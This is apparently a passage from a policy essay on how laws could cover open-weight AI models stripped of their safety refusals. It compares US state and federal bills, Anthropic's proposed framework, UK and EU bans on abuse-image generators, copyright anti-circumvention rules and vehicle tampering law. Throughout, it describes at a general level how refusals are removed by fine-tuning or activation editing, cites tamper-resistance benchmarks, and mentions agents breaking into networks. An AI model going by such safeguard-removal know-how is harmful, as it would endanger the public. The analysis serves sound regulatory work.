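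Howard proposed regulating the deployment of AI systems rather than the release of weights. He reasoned that weights are only a list of numbers and can do no harm until somebody runs them as part of a system. His rule would add up the compute of every model in a system, including merges and fine-tuned versions, so a company could not avoid it by combining several small models. The rule would be practical to apply to a business like Abliteration, which runs a stripped model for customers. A criminal who runs a copy at home is also deploying a system, but regulators are unlikely to find that person. In such cases, release is the last point at which they can deal with a known company.

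### The veto and the state laws that followed

In his veto message, Newsom mainly argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not address the argument about derivatives. His first criticism applies strongly to stripped models, most of which are made from models trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But that criticism concerns the threshold, which a legislature could lower while keeping the derivative rule.

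California did not revive the vetoed bill, but in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls it the first enforceable regulatory framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems, and describes its approach as "structured transparency". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the legislature had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it, giving up safety and liability provisions.

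SB 53 mentions modified models, but mainly those that the developer modifies itself. A frontier developer must publish a report on a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, before releasing it. A person becomes a frontier developer only by using or planning to use enough compute to meet the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which includes compute used for fine-tuning. Someone who strips the safeguards from a frontier model in an afternoon therefore has no duties under the law, and the original developer does not have to report on a version that somebody else made.

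The law comes closest to covering stripped models in its list of critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state. The list includes unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. This excludes the ordinary stripped copy, because a licence that lets anyone modify the weights makes the modification authorised, and because developers don't have to report a dangerous copy until it has hurt someone.

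New York's RAISE Act came closer to naming the loss of a safeguard. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 treated a critical failure of the controls that limit people's ability to modify a frontier model as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, but these examine the developer, not the people who later change its models.

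Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from earlier in 2026 does not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident, whereas these state laws do. This matters for stripped models because a regulator that learns of one early might still limit who can buy access to it, while a report made after an attack would mostly help investigators.

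### Three bills in Congress

That federal draft, the Great American AI Act, led to the first of three bills that were before Congress or in circulation in early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The July version based a developer's duties on its size. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it focused on only "the handful of companies" at the frontier. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

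The other two are the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published as a discussion draft on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

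| Bill | Who would test models | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer must obtain approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

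All three systems examine a model before its developer releases it, which is the right time for open weights. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not discuss modified copies, though, which would be the hardest case for these systems. Under a licensing scheme like MONITOR's, for example, a stripped copy might need its own approval, or the original model's approval might cover it. If it needs its own, every company that fine-tunes a licensed model could need a new approval too, unless the law separates harmful changes from harmless ones. If the original approval covers it, examiners should test a stripped copy before granting that approval.

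In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the SAFE bill's power to stop a model as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. This power has a similar limit, because an emergency order could stop a hosted model within minutes but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. The Commerce Secretary would have the power almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

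SAFE also contains the most ambitious liability rule of the three. As Hashim and colleagues summarise it, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Whether the rule covers a safety-stripped copy depends partly on the word "their", because a copy modified by someone else may no longer count as the developer's model. SB 1047 addressed this with its list of derivatives and its compute cut-off, and a federal bill would need something similar to make liability clear to developers and victims.

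The other word, "unintended", could refer to the developer's intention or the user's. When an AI agent breaks into a company's network while doing an unrelated task, neither of them intended it. When a criminal tells a stripped model to break into the network, the user intends the attack and only the developer does not. If the developer's intention is what counts, the rule could make the developer liable for crimes committed with copies it never saw. If the user's intention counts, the rule fits runaway agents well but does little about stripped models, which are dangerous mainly because they do what users tell them to do.

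A liability rule could instead hold the person who removed the safeguards liable first, and the original developer only if it could have foreseen, when it released the model, that stripped copies would be dangerous. The developer would still have some incentive to prevent harm, without being responsible for every modification. But victims often couldn't find the person who modified the model, so they would sue the developer anyway. Trahan's separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

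Senate negotiators have also discussed a general duty of care. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading talks in September on a bill that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Such a duty could cover stripped models even without a derivative clause, since a careful designer would consider how easily people could remove the safeguards. But the three companies named as having the relevant American models were Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose most capable models are closed. The negotiators also considered overriding state AI laws.

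Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has written a draft statute whose definition of "model" includes "fine-tuned derivatives". The draft aims to replace state rules on how developers design, train and release models with a single national framework, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. A broad definition of "model" extended the developer's duties in SB 1047, but in a statute like Ball's it could prevent a state from making its own rules for the release of stripped copies.

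### "Materially weaker safeguards"

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, comes closer than the other proposals to describing a stripped model. It sets out the duties Anthropic wants governments to place on large developers. Anthropic is an interested party because it sells closed models and would have to follow the rules. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

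One proposed duty is to publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities, risks and test results. A developer would have to publish one for a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones, or that is "deployed under materially weaker safeguards" than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability. The comparison is made separately for the risks of biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research.

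As the core of a definition, this wording has several advantages over those in earlier laws. It covers refusals trained into the weights as well as filters around them, because it refers to the safeguards under which a model is deployed. It requires only that protection has become weaker, so nobody has to prove that the change was deliberate or identify the technique. A model that has only started to write pornography would not qualify, since that is not one of the four risks. The condition about capability also helps the regulator, because a stripped copy is almost exactly as capable as its original. That similarity is what makes the Joint Research Centre study's distance measure so poor at finding stripped models.

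The copy of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic's researchers stripped is a clear case because it lost nearly all its refusals. A drop in the refusal rate from 90 to 80 percent would be more doubtful, and the framework does not specify how to measure a safeguard's strength. A regulator could count refusals or time how long a skilled tester needs to get a dangerous answer, but the two methods might give different results.

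The wording also leaves unclear which earlier model a new one is compared with. The test for greater capability uses models that the developer "has previously deployed", but the test for weaker safeguards uses "a previously deployed covered model", which could include another company's. If it does, a developer that had always published weights without filters would need a system card whenever a rival's closed model of similar capability had stronger safeguards. If only the developer's own models count, it could keep its safeguards equally weak from one model to the next and never trigger the clause.

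Abliteration would probably fall outside the duty on either reading, because the duty applies to large developers and a start-up selling a modified copy of somebody else's model is unlikely to meet the revenue or spending test. Even a company that owed a system card could publish one and keep selling. To turn the phrase into a rule about stripped models, a legislator would have to apply it to anyone who supplies a modified version, name the original as the reference model and attach a stronger consequence than publishing a system card.

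The framework also treats some uses of weakened models as legitimate. It would require outside evaluators to protect any access they have to versions "with safety mitigations reduced or removed", in proportion to the damage a leak could do. A definition based on weaker safeguards would need an exception for these evaluators. This clause is a reasonable template because it depends on how securely they hold the version rather than on their stated reasons for wanting it.

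### "Malicious modification"

The framework would also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, including "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a covered model's weights. Unlike SB 53, the framework does not require that anyone be hurt for such a modification to count as an incident. But the three adjectives narrow the clause considerably.

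The clause fits an intruder who breaks into a company's servers and plants a backdoor in a model, but it fits open-weight models badly. If the licence allows anyone to modify the weights, a person who strips the model's safeguards is authorised to do so, whatever they plan to do next. Some licences forbid particular uses, and a developer could argue that these licences do not authorise modifying the model for those uses. But a court would have to infer the person's purpose from whatever evidence they left.

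The word "malicious" raises the same difficulty. A security researcher, a company selling to security researchers and a criminal can all produce identical weights. The criminal is malicious and the researcher is not, but the company may not know which of its customers are malicious. Without the word, the text would cover all three.

The reporting duty also depends on what the developer knows, and developers mostly learn what happens to downloaded weights from other people. If the clause did cover stripped copies of open-weight models, people who had searched a hosting site could send a developer thousands of reports, and the developer would have to decide which modifications were malicious within the 15 days.

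Critics have questioned how much Anthropic's proposals serve its own interests, especially since October, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

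Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and seemed to put business interests ahead of safety. Anthropic agreed to revise it after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). For stripped models, the main obstacle would be the word "imminent". A newly published open-weight model may pose no imminent danger while its refusals are intact. By the time someone has stripped it and planned an attack, blocking the release would achieve little.

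### Rules based on where a model comes from

American rules for developers have another gap, because many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. A derivative clause would make Z.ai responsible for stripped copies of GLM-5.3, but California could hardly enforce it against a company with no business there. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed a different kind of rule, restricting the use of Chinese models in federal work.

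This rule is also about provenance, but it puts the duty on the user. A contractor would have to know where its model came from, and the government could enforce the rule by refusing to pay or by ending the contract, which is a much more practical threat than a fine against an anonymous uploader. The rule would apply regardless of how the model behaves, so there would be no arguments about prompts or refusal rates.

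Excluding Chinese models would be a very inaccurate way to control stripped models. It would bar an unmodified Chinese model that refuses every dangerous request but allow a stripped copy of Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It would also affect only federal work, and a contractor writing software for an agency is not the user people worry about most. The chairs were concerned about the security of government systems, for which a model's origin may be a more relevant test.

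Even a model's origin needs a definition once people modify it. If an American company fine-tunes one of Alibaba's Qwen models on its own data, the weights are still almost entirely Alibaba's work, although the company may sell the result under an American name. A rule based on descent would still count the retrained Qwen 2 in Howard's example as Chinese, even though it no longer repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. With a compute cut-off like California's, the rule would still cover nearly all fine-tuned versions of Chinese models. The agency would depend on contractors to disclose the original model, or on an audit that compares their weights with published Chinese ones.

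## Laws that ban a tool by its purpose or forbid removing a safeguard

A law can ban making or supplying a tool for a forbidden use, as new British and European rules do for certain AI image generators. It can also ban removing a safeguard that the law required a manufacturer to install, as American law does for the pollution controls on cars. Neither method requires measuring the tool's behaviour or tracing its origin. Legislators did not write any of these laws for safety-stripped text models, but they could use either method to cover them.

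### Britain's ban on abuse-image generators

People who want AI images of child sexual abuse often train an ordinary image model further on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such images, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. British law already banned the images but not the models used to make them.

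Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating such images or facilitating their creation. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers a file of weights as well as a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but section 72 was still not in force in late August.

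A prosecutor only needs to show what somebody made or adapted the model for, without counting refusals or comparing the model with its original. For a fine-tuned image model, the evidence may come from the training pictures, the file name and the images the model produces.

The section does not use the words "knowingly" or "intentionally". The phrase "for use for creating" seems to require a purpose when someone makes or adapts a model, but the section does not specify whether a court should look at the maker's own aim or at what the model is evidently suited to. If someone is charged with possessing or supplying a model, the prosecution must show that it is a generator, and the defendant must then prove that they did not know this and had no cause to suspect it.

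Other defences protect people who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. There are also defences for people preventing or investigating crime, the intelligence services, and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A hosting site does not commit the offence by storing a user's upload if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out.

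This offence does not depend on whether a model has safeguards. A general image model without a filter may produce abuse images when asked, but its developer did not make it for that purpose. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. Baroness Kidron, who had proposed an earlier version, complained in the House of Lords that the government had narrowed it to files "deliberately and exclusively" created for abuse, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial extracts* (2026). The enacted text doesn't contain the word "exclusively", so it would probably cover a model adapted for both abuse images and legal pornography. But Kidron was right that the offence does not apply to a developer who is only careless.

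Kidron proposed to fill that gap with a separate duty. Under her amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), providers of online services, including large language models, would have had to assess how likely people were to use their services to create abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it. Providers regulated under the Online Safety Act would have reported to Ofcom and agreed measures to reduce the risk within 14 days, and others would have notified the National Crime Agency.

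The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121 in March 2026. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, argued that it would duplicate existing rules and create legal uncertainty. He pointed to a government amendment that would bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Kidron replied that officials had told her the government's version covered only chatbots, not generative models in general. Lord Davies of Gower, for the opposition, supported the aim but asked what objective standard a company's risk assessment would have to meet. Any law that penalises weak safeguards raises the same question, because a court needs to know how strong they should have been.

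### Permission to test

Testing whether a model can produce abuse images is legally risky because the test itself may create an illegal image. A minister told the Lords in November 2025 that testers could face prosecution, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government wrote in a memorandum to the UK Parliament that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" without such tests.

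Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, allow the Secretary of State to create a defence for authorised testers. These testers could examine whether somebody made or adapted a system to create prohibited material, or whether a system made for something else can create it. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* described the government's plan to let technology companies and child safety charities check models before release. Testers are not protected until the minister makes regulations and authorises them. The minister can also attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation.

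A law that banned possessing stripped text models would need a similar exception for people who study them. Authorisation is much easier to check than motives, since a police officer can ask for the document. But requiring it would exclude independent researchers who had not applied or whom the minister had turned down, and some of the best-known work on stripped models has come from people outside large companies.

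### Nudification tools and the defence of reasonable steps

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, also in force since 29 June, creates a separate offence for tools that generate fake intimate images, often called nudification tools. It applies to anyone who makes or adapts a tool for generating such images, or who supplies or offers one for that purpose. The maximum sentence is three years. Possession alone is not an offence.

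Here the Act does specify a test for purpose, which is whether a reasonable person who considered all the circumstances would conclude that the defendant made or supplied the tool for this use. The maker's private intention therefore matters less than the advertising, the design and the customers. Calling an undressing app a fashion editor would do little for the seller's defence if the app's only working feature removed clothes.

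A defendant can use safeguards as a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to create intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The maker of an app that lets adults make nude pictures of themselves could point to its identity checks, for example. Someone who had deleted such a check from another company's app would find this defence very difficult to prove. However, a lack of safeguards is not enough to convict anyone, because the prosecution must first show that the tool was for making intimate images.

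The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for the police, followed in October. The list of offences for which the minister can authorise testers does not include making or supplying these generators. This omission doesn't affect testers who only hold a nudification tool, since that is not an offence, but a tester who built one or passed it to a colleague would need another defence, such as preventing crime.

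### The European ban and a Californian law

The EU goes further by treating missing safeguards as part of the violation. In July 2026, its Digital Omnibus added two prohibitions to the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Both have applied since 2 December 2026 to anyone who places such a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*).

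Under the provisional deal that negotiators reached in May, the ban would also cover selling a system designed for other purposes if it lacks "reasonable safety measures" to prevent it from creating such content, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) describes the final version as a conditional ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the final version specifies when the ban applies in more detail than either the Council or the Parliament had proposed.

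The difference between the British and European approaches is clearest for a general product. In the Lords debate, Hanson mentioned that people had recently used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual deepfakes. A prosecutor would struggle to show that xAI made a general chatbot for that purpose. A regulator that can examine safety measures has an easier case, because it needs to show only that the company could reasonably have done more to prevent the deepfakes.

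The European wording is still open to dispute. Scanning every image, for example, is a reasonable measure for a company running a model on its own computers, but impossible for someone who publishes weights and never sees the output. There is also a question of scope, because the ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as an interface. A business that builds an app on a stripped image model is clearly supplying a system, but a person who uploads only the weights could argue that they are not.

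EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a European network of digital rights groups, describes the bans as "purported to address real harms". It criticises legislators for rushing them and for using the wrong process when the AI Act already provided a legitimate one. Violations fall under the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which is more than twice the maximum for a provider of a general-purpose model.

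California relies on civil lawsuits. Its Assembly Bill 621, in force since January 2026, strengthened an existing right to sue over sexually explicit fakes made without consent. It defines a deepfake pornography service as one whose primary purpose is to create such material. Companies that keep these services running, such as web hosts and payment processors, are presumed to be knowingly helping if they continue for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service does. Public prosecutors can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, or $50,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

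San Francisco had already shown that lawsuits can disrupt such businesses. In August 2024 its city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under older consumer and privacy laws, and by June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California. Unlike a model file on a private computer, the sites depended on public web addresses and paying customers.

| Law | What it covers | Role of missing safeguards | Status |
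|---|---|---|---|
| UK, abuse-image generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for this use | None | Enacted in April 2026, not in force in late August |
| UK, nudification tools | Making, adapting or supplying a tool for this use | A supplier who took all reasonable steps has a defence | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| EU, both kinds of image | Selling, putting into service or using a system | Can make a general system illegal | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
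| California, sexual deepfakes | Creating or sharing fakes without consent, running a service for it, or knowingly helping | None | In force since 1 January 2026 |

### Tools for breaking digital locks

American copyright law has a much older ban on tools. Section 1201 of the copyright code, which Congress passed in 1998, concerns digital locks such as the encryption on a DVD. It forbids people to break a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids them to make or supply tools for doing so. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three tests:

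- somebody designed or produced it primarily to break such a lock
- it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from breaking one
- the supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it for breaking one.

Because meeting one test is enough, a program that does nothing except decrypt films is illegal even if its web page describes it as a research tool. A program with many ordinary uses can also become illegal for a supplier who advertises it for decrypting films.

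Section 1201 probably does not apply to refusal training, because a lock under the statute controls access to a copyrighted work, while a refusal controls what a model writes. Someone who has lawfully downloaded the weights already has access to them. But a legislator could copy the three tests into a law that protects AI safeguards instead of copyright locks.

If an AI statute copied section 1201's tests, they would cover programs that remove refusals much better than the models those programs produce. A removal program is designed primarily to defeat a safeguard and may have little other commercial use. A stripped model doesn't defeat a safeguard, because someone has already removed it. The model is more like a decrypted film than a decryption program, and section 1201 does not ban decrypted films (ordinary copyright law deals with those). An AI statute would have to name both the removal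 tool and the modified model, and exempt general research software for activation editing.

Enforcement of section 1201 has worked fairly well against businesses but has done little to stop copies of banned software from spreading. In 2000 a federal court ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop publishing a program that decrypted DVDs, and an appeals court upheld the order the next year. By then people had copied the program across the internet and printed its code on T-shirts. In 2024 the developers of a program that ran Nintendo's console games on other machines agreed to pay Nintendo $2.4 million and shut the project down, but other people then published copies of its code. Violators can also face criminal prosecution. In 2022 a member of a group that sold devices for playing pirated Nintendo games received a 40-month prison sentence.

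Much of this enforcement depends on copyright owners, who lose money when a lock fails and can pay lawyers to sue. Nobody has an equivalent interest in protecting an open-weight model's refusals. The developer may regret that people remove them but earns nothing from each intact copy, and the people most at risk don't know in advance that they will be victims. A similar law for AI would therefore depend mainly on a public agency to enforce it.

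Companies have also tried to use section 1201 for purposes Congress did not intend. Lexmark, a printer manufacturer, invoked it against a supplier of chips for rival toner cartridges, and a maker of garage door openers invoked it against a competitor's remote control. Appeals courts rejected both claims in 2004. A broad ban on weakening AI safeguards could invite similar lawsuits, for instance from a developer trying to stop rivals from fine-tuning its model.

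### The 2024 decision on AI research

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain people from the ban on breaking digital locks, with advice from the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to study generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. They feared that getting around a company's restrictions to test its model might break the law.

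The Librarian refused the exemption, following the Register's advice. The Register accepted that the research was valuable but concluded that section 1201 was not what impeded it. The main obstacles came from AI companies' control over their own services. A company could, for example, close the account of a researcher who broke its terms of use, and an exemption from copyright law would not have made it reopen the account.

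The decision left an existing exemption for security research in place and did not declare AI safety research illegal. It shows that researchers who test models through a company's service mainly need that company's permission. A ban on removing safeguards would create a new legal obstacle for researchers who study downloaded weights. To be of much use, an exemption from that ban would also have to cover the tools for removing safeguards. The Librarian's exemptions cover only the act of breaking a lock, so a researcher with an exemption may still have no lawful supplier of the tools.

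### Removing a required emission control

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, forbids anyone to remove or disable a device or design element that a manufacturer installed on a vehicle to comply with the emission rules (Section 7522 of Title 42 of the US Code). After the vehicle has been sold, this ban applies only to people who act knowingly. The section also forbids anyone to make, sell or install a part if "a principal effect" of the part is to defeat such a device or element and they know, or should know, that people will use it that way.

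The wording concerns a part's effect, so selling a part as suitable only for racing can still break the law. An inspector needs to prove only that a control the law required is missing or no longer works, not that the truck harmed anybody or even that it was dirtier than the average truck on the road.

Before selling vehicles, a manufacturer must meet emission standards and obtain a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each group of similar vehicles. The application describes the controls, and each vehicle carries a label identifying them, so an inspector can open the bonnet and compare the truck with a known original. Under Section 1201, a court needs no such original because it can judge a decryption program by its design, uses and marketing.

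The certificate also protects harmless changes. Under a policy dating from 1974, the EPA generally does not act against someone who changes a vehicle and has a documented, reasonable basis for believing that its emissions will not rise. A garage can fit a different exhaust without EPA approval if tests show that the vehicle still meets the standard. The test results also give the garage a clear way to show that it acted properly.

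Even with these advantages, enforcement against individual owners has been weak. In 2020 the EPA estimated that people had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade, roughly 15 percent of the trucks originally certified with those controls. It then made sellers and installers of the necessary parts a national enforcement priority. In the four years to September 2023 it completed 172 civil cases, with penalties totalling $55.5 million.

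Large manufacturers have paid far more. In a settlement announced in December 2023, the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a $1.675 billion civil penalty after regulators accused it of fitting hundreds of thousands of truck engines with software that defeated emissions controls. Online marketplaces have been harder to hold liable. The government sued eBay over more than 343,000 defeat devices sold on its site, but a judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that eBay was not the seller and that federal law protected it from liability for other people's listings. Hugging Face might make a similar argument about models its users upload.

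Enforcement has since weakened. Section 7522 carries only civil penalties, so prosecutors had brought criminal cases under another part of the Act, which forbids tampering with monitoring devices. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned a Wyoming mechanic who had been sentenced to prison for disabling emission systems. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems, although civil cases could continue. The ban's wording did not change, but most offenders now faced at most a fine.

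### Whether AI models have a certified original

AI models have no equivalent certificate. Developers often publish the results of their own safety tests, but no American or European authority certifies a model's refusals and keeps the approved version for comparison. China comes closest, because companies file their chatbots with the regulator along with the results of the refusal test. But these filings cover services rather than models, and the 2025 standard no longer requires companies to build on a filed model.

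Few laws require developers to install a safeguard, either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework but doesn't require refusal training. The EU AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk might require it for the most advanced models, but the Act doesn't specify which refusals a model needs. Developers of most open-weight models can lawfully skip refusal training.

Without a duty to include safeguards, a ban on removing them could treat equally dangerous models differently. Suppose one company releases a model that refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests, and another releases an equally capable model that refuses 10 percent. If someone strips the first model until it also refuses only 10 percent, the two are equally dangerous, but only the stripped one is illegal. A developer could spare its customers legal trouble by leaving out the refusals from the start.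 The Clean Air Act avoids this problem because manufacturers can't sell new cars without the required emission controls.

A legislator could create a baseline for AI by requiring developers to deposit a model's original weights with a regulator, along with a description of its trained safeguards and its score on a standard set of dangerous requests. The regulator could record a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The fingerprint would identify exact copies but not show how other copies had been altered, since compressing a model to run on a laptop also changes the fingerprint. To check an altered copy, an examiner would have to repeat the test or use a comparison like Hurtado's, with the deposited weights as the reference model.

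If there were a baseline, the other parts of the Clean Air Act would transfer quite well. The word "knowingly" would protect a company whose fine-tuning weakened refusals by accident. A safe harbour modelled on the EPA's policy on harmless changes could protect companies that run the standard test before and after fine-tuning and find no significant drop in refusals. But the regulator would again be measuring refusals, which would bring back most of the problems of the Chinese test.

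Copying makes stripped models harder to police than altered trucks. A mechanic has to disable the emissions controls on each truck separately, but someone who strips one model can give copies to thousands of people at almost no cost. Trucks also have number plates and, in some states, regular inspections, while a model on a private computer has neither. If the EPA could not keep half a million trucks in their certified condition, an AI regulator is unlikely to do better with private copies. It would have to concentrate on the people who supply stripped models or sell access to them.

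### Purpose and general text models

The British ban on abuse-image generators has a much easier target than a ban on safety-stripped text models would. Training an image model on abuse pictures suits it to one crime, and the resulting model often shows what it was trained for. Removing a text model's refusals makes it more likely to help with many things at once, including malware, erotic fiction, and examples of threats for training a filter, and the weights don't show which of these the person had in mind.

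The new British offences concern images, so they would not cover most stripped text models, including one that writes stories about child abuse. A text model that helped somebody write prompts for an image generator might "facilitate" the creation of abuse images, but the prosecution would have to show that somebody had made or adapted the model for that use.

Hacking is a better test, because Britain already has a purpose law for hacking tools. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply an article intending it to be used to commit a hacking offence, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. An article can be a program or data, so model weights would probably qualify. Security testers and criminals use the same tools, so a company that supplied a stripped model to both could say that it intended only the lawful use. A prosecutor would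 then have to show that the company at least believed a crime was likely.

Supporters of a purpose test can reply that courts often infer intention from how someone sells a product. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a product to promote copyright infringement is liable for its users' infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. The evidence against two file-sharing companies included their efforts to attract former users of Napster, which courts had found to be enabling infringement, and the fact that they had not tried to filter out copyrighted files. The Court said the missing filter supported the other evidence but would not have been enough by itself.

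The same reasoning could work against some sellers of stripped models. Suppliers who advertise on a criminal forum, promise help with stealing bank details and answer customers' questions about avoiding the police have provided good evidence of their purpose. Abliteration is a harder case. It advertised a stripped model for offensive hacking, but companies lawfully hire people to attack their own systems, so the advertisement would attract both lawful and criminal customers. A prosecutor would need internal messages or sales records to show which kind the company wanted.

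Marketing is more useful as evidence of purpose than as a definition. A company could escape a rule based on labels by changing its slogan, but its earlier advertisements, customer list and support messages would still count against it under a rule based on purpose. An anonymous person who uploads a stripped model with no description leaves far less evidence. The uploader might be a criminal, a researcher or somebody who just dislikes refusals, and if a court could not tell which, it would have to acquit.

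The reasonable-steps defence in Britain's nudification law offers a way to deal with such cases without proving which crime the supplier had in mind. A statute could forbid people to supply a model they know has been stripped of required refusals, unless they take all reasonable steps to prevent its use for listed crimes. A company that runs the model itself could check its customers, block certain requests and keep records. Someone who publishes the weights for open download cannot do any of this, so they would find the defence almost impossible to prove. The law would therefore amount to a ban on publishing stripped models, which in the United States might conflict with the constitutional protection of speech.

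## Requiring safeguards that are hard to remove

A law can also require the original developer to release only models whose safeguards take a set amount of effort to remove. Nobody would then have to recognise a stripped copy or prove what its maker intended, because the developer would have to meet that standard before releasing the weights. California's vetoed bill and the EU's Code of Practice both implied such a duty, but neither specified how much effort was enough.

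### A definition with a budget

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a safeguard from a model's weights. A testable rule could work as follows: a model passes if no attack within a stated budget of data, compute and skill raises a named dangerous ability, or the rate at which the model complies with dangerous requests, above a stated level. In symbols, the model passes if

R(a(M)) ≤ r for every attack a that costs no more than B.

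M is the model, a(M) is the copy that the attack produces, R is the examiner's score for how dangerous that copy is, r is the highest score allowed, and B is the budget.

The result is meaningful only if the budget B is specified. Every model would fail if the budget were unlimited because, as Casper and colleagues accept, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. A budget of zero would make the rule an ordinary refusal test like China's.

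*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test result depends on the size of the attack. It gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B a published defence against tampering and scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully they complied and how specific and convincing they were. A small attack used at most 64 training steps, each adjusting the weights once on a small batch of text, with 2 percent harmful data. After it, the defended model scored 0.07 and an undefended one 0.56. After a full-strength attack, the defended model scored at least 0.82. If the highest score allowed were 0.3, the defended model would pass a test that used the small attack and fail one that used the full-strength attack.

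Ratings for safes already specify the attacker, the tools and the time. The TL-15 rating, cited in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but not that it is impossible to open.

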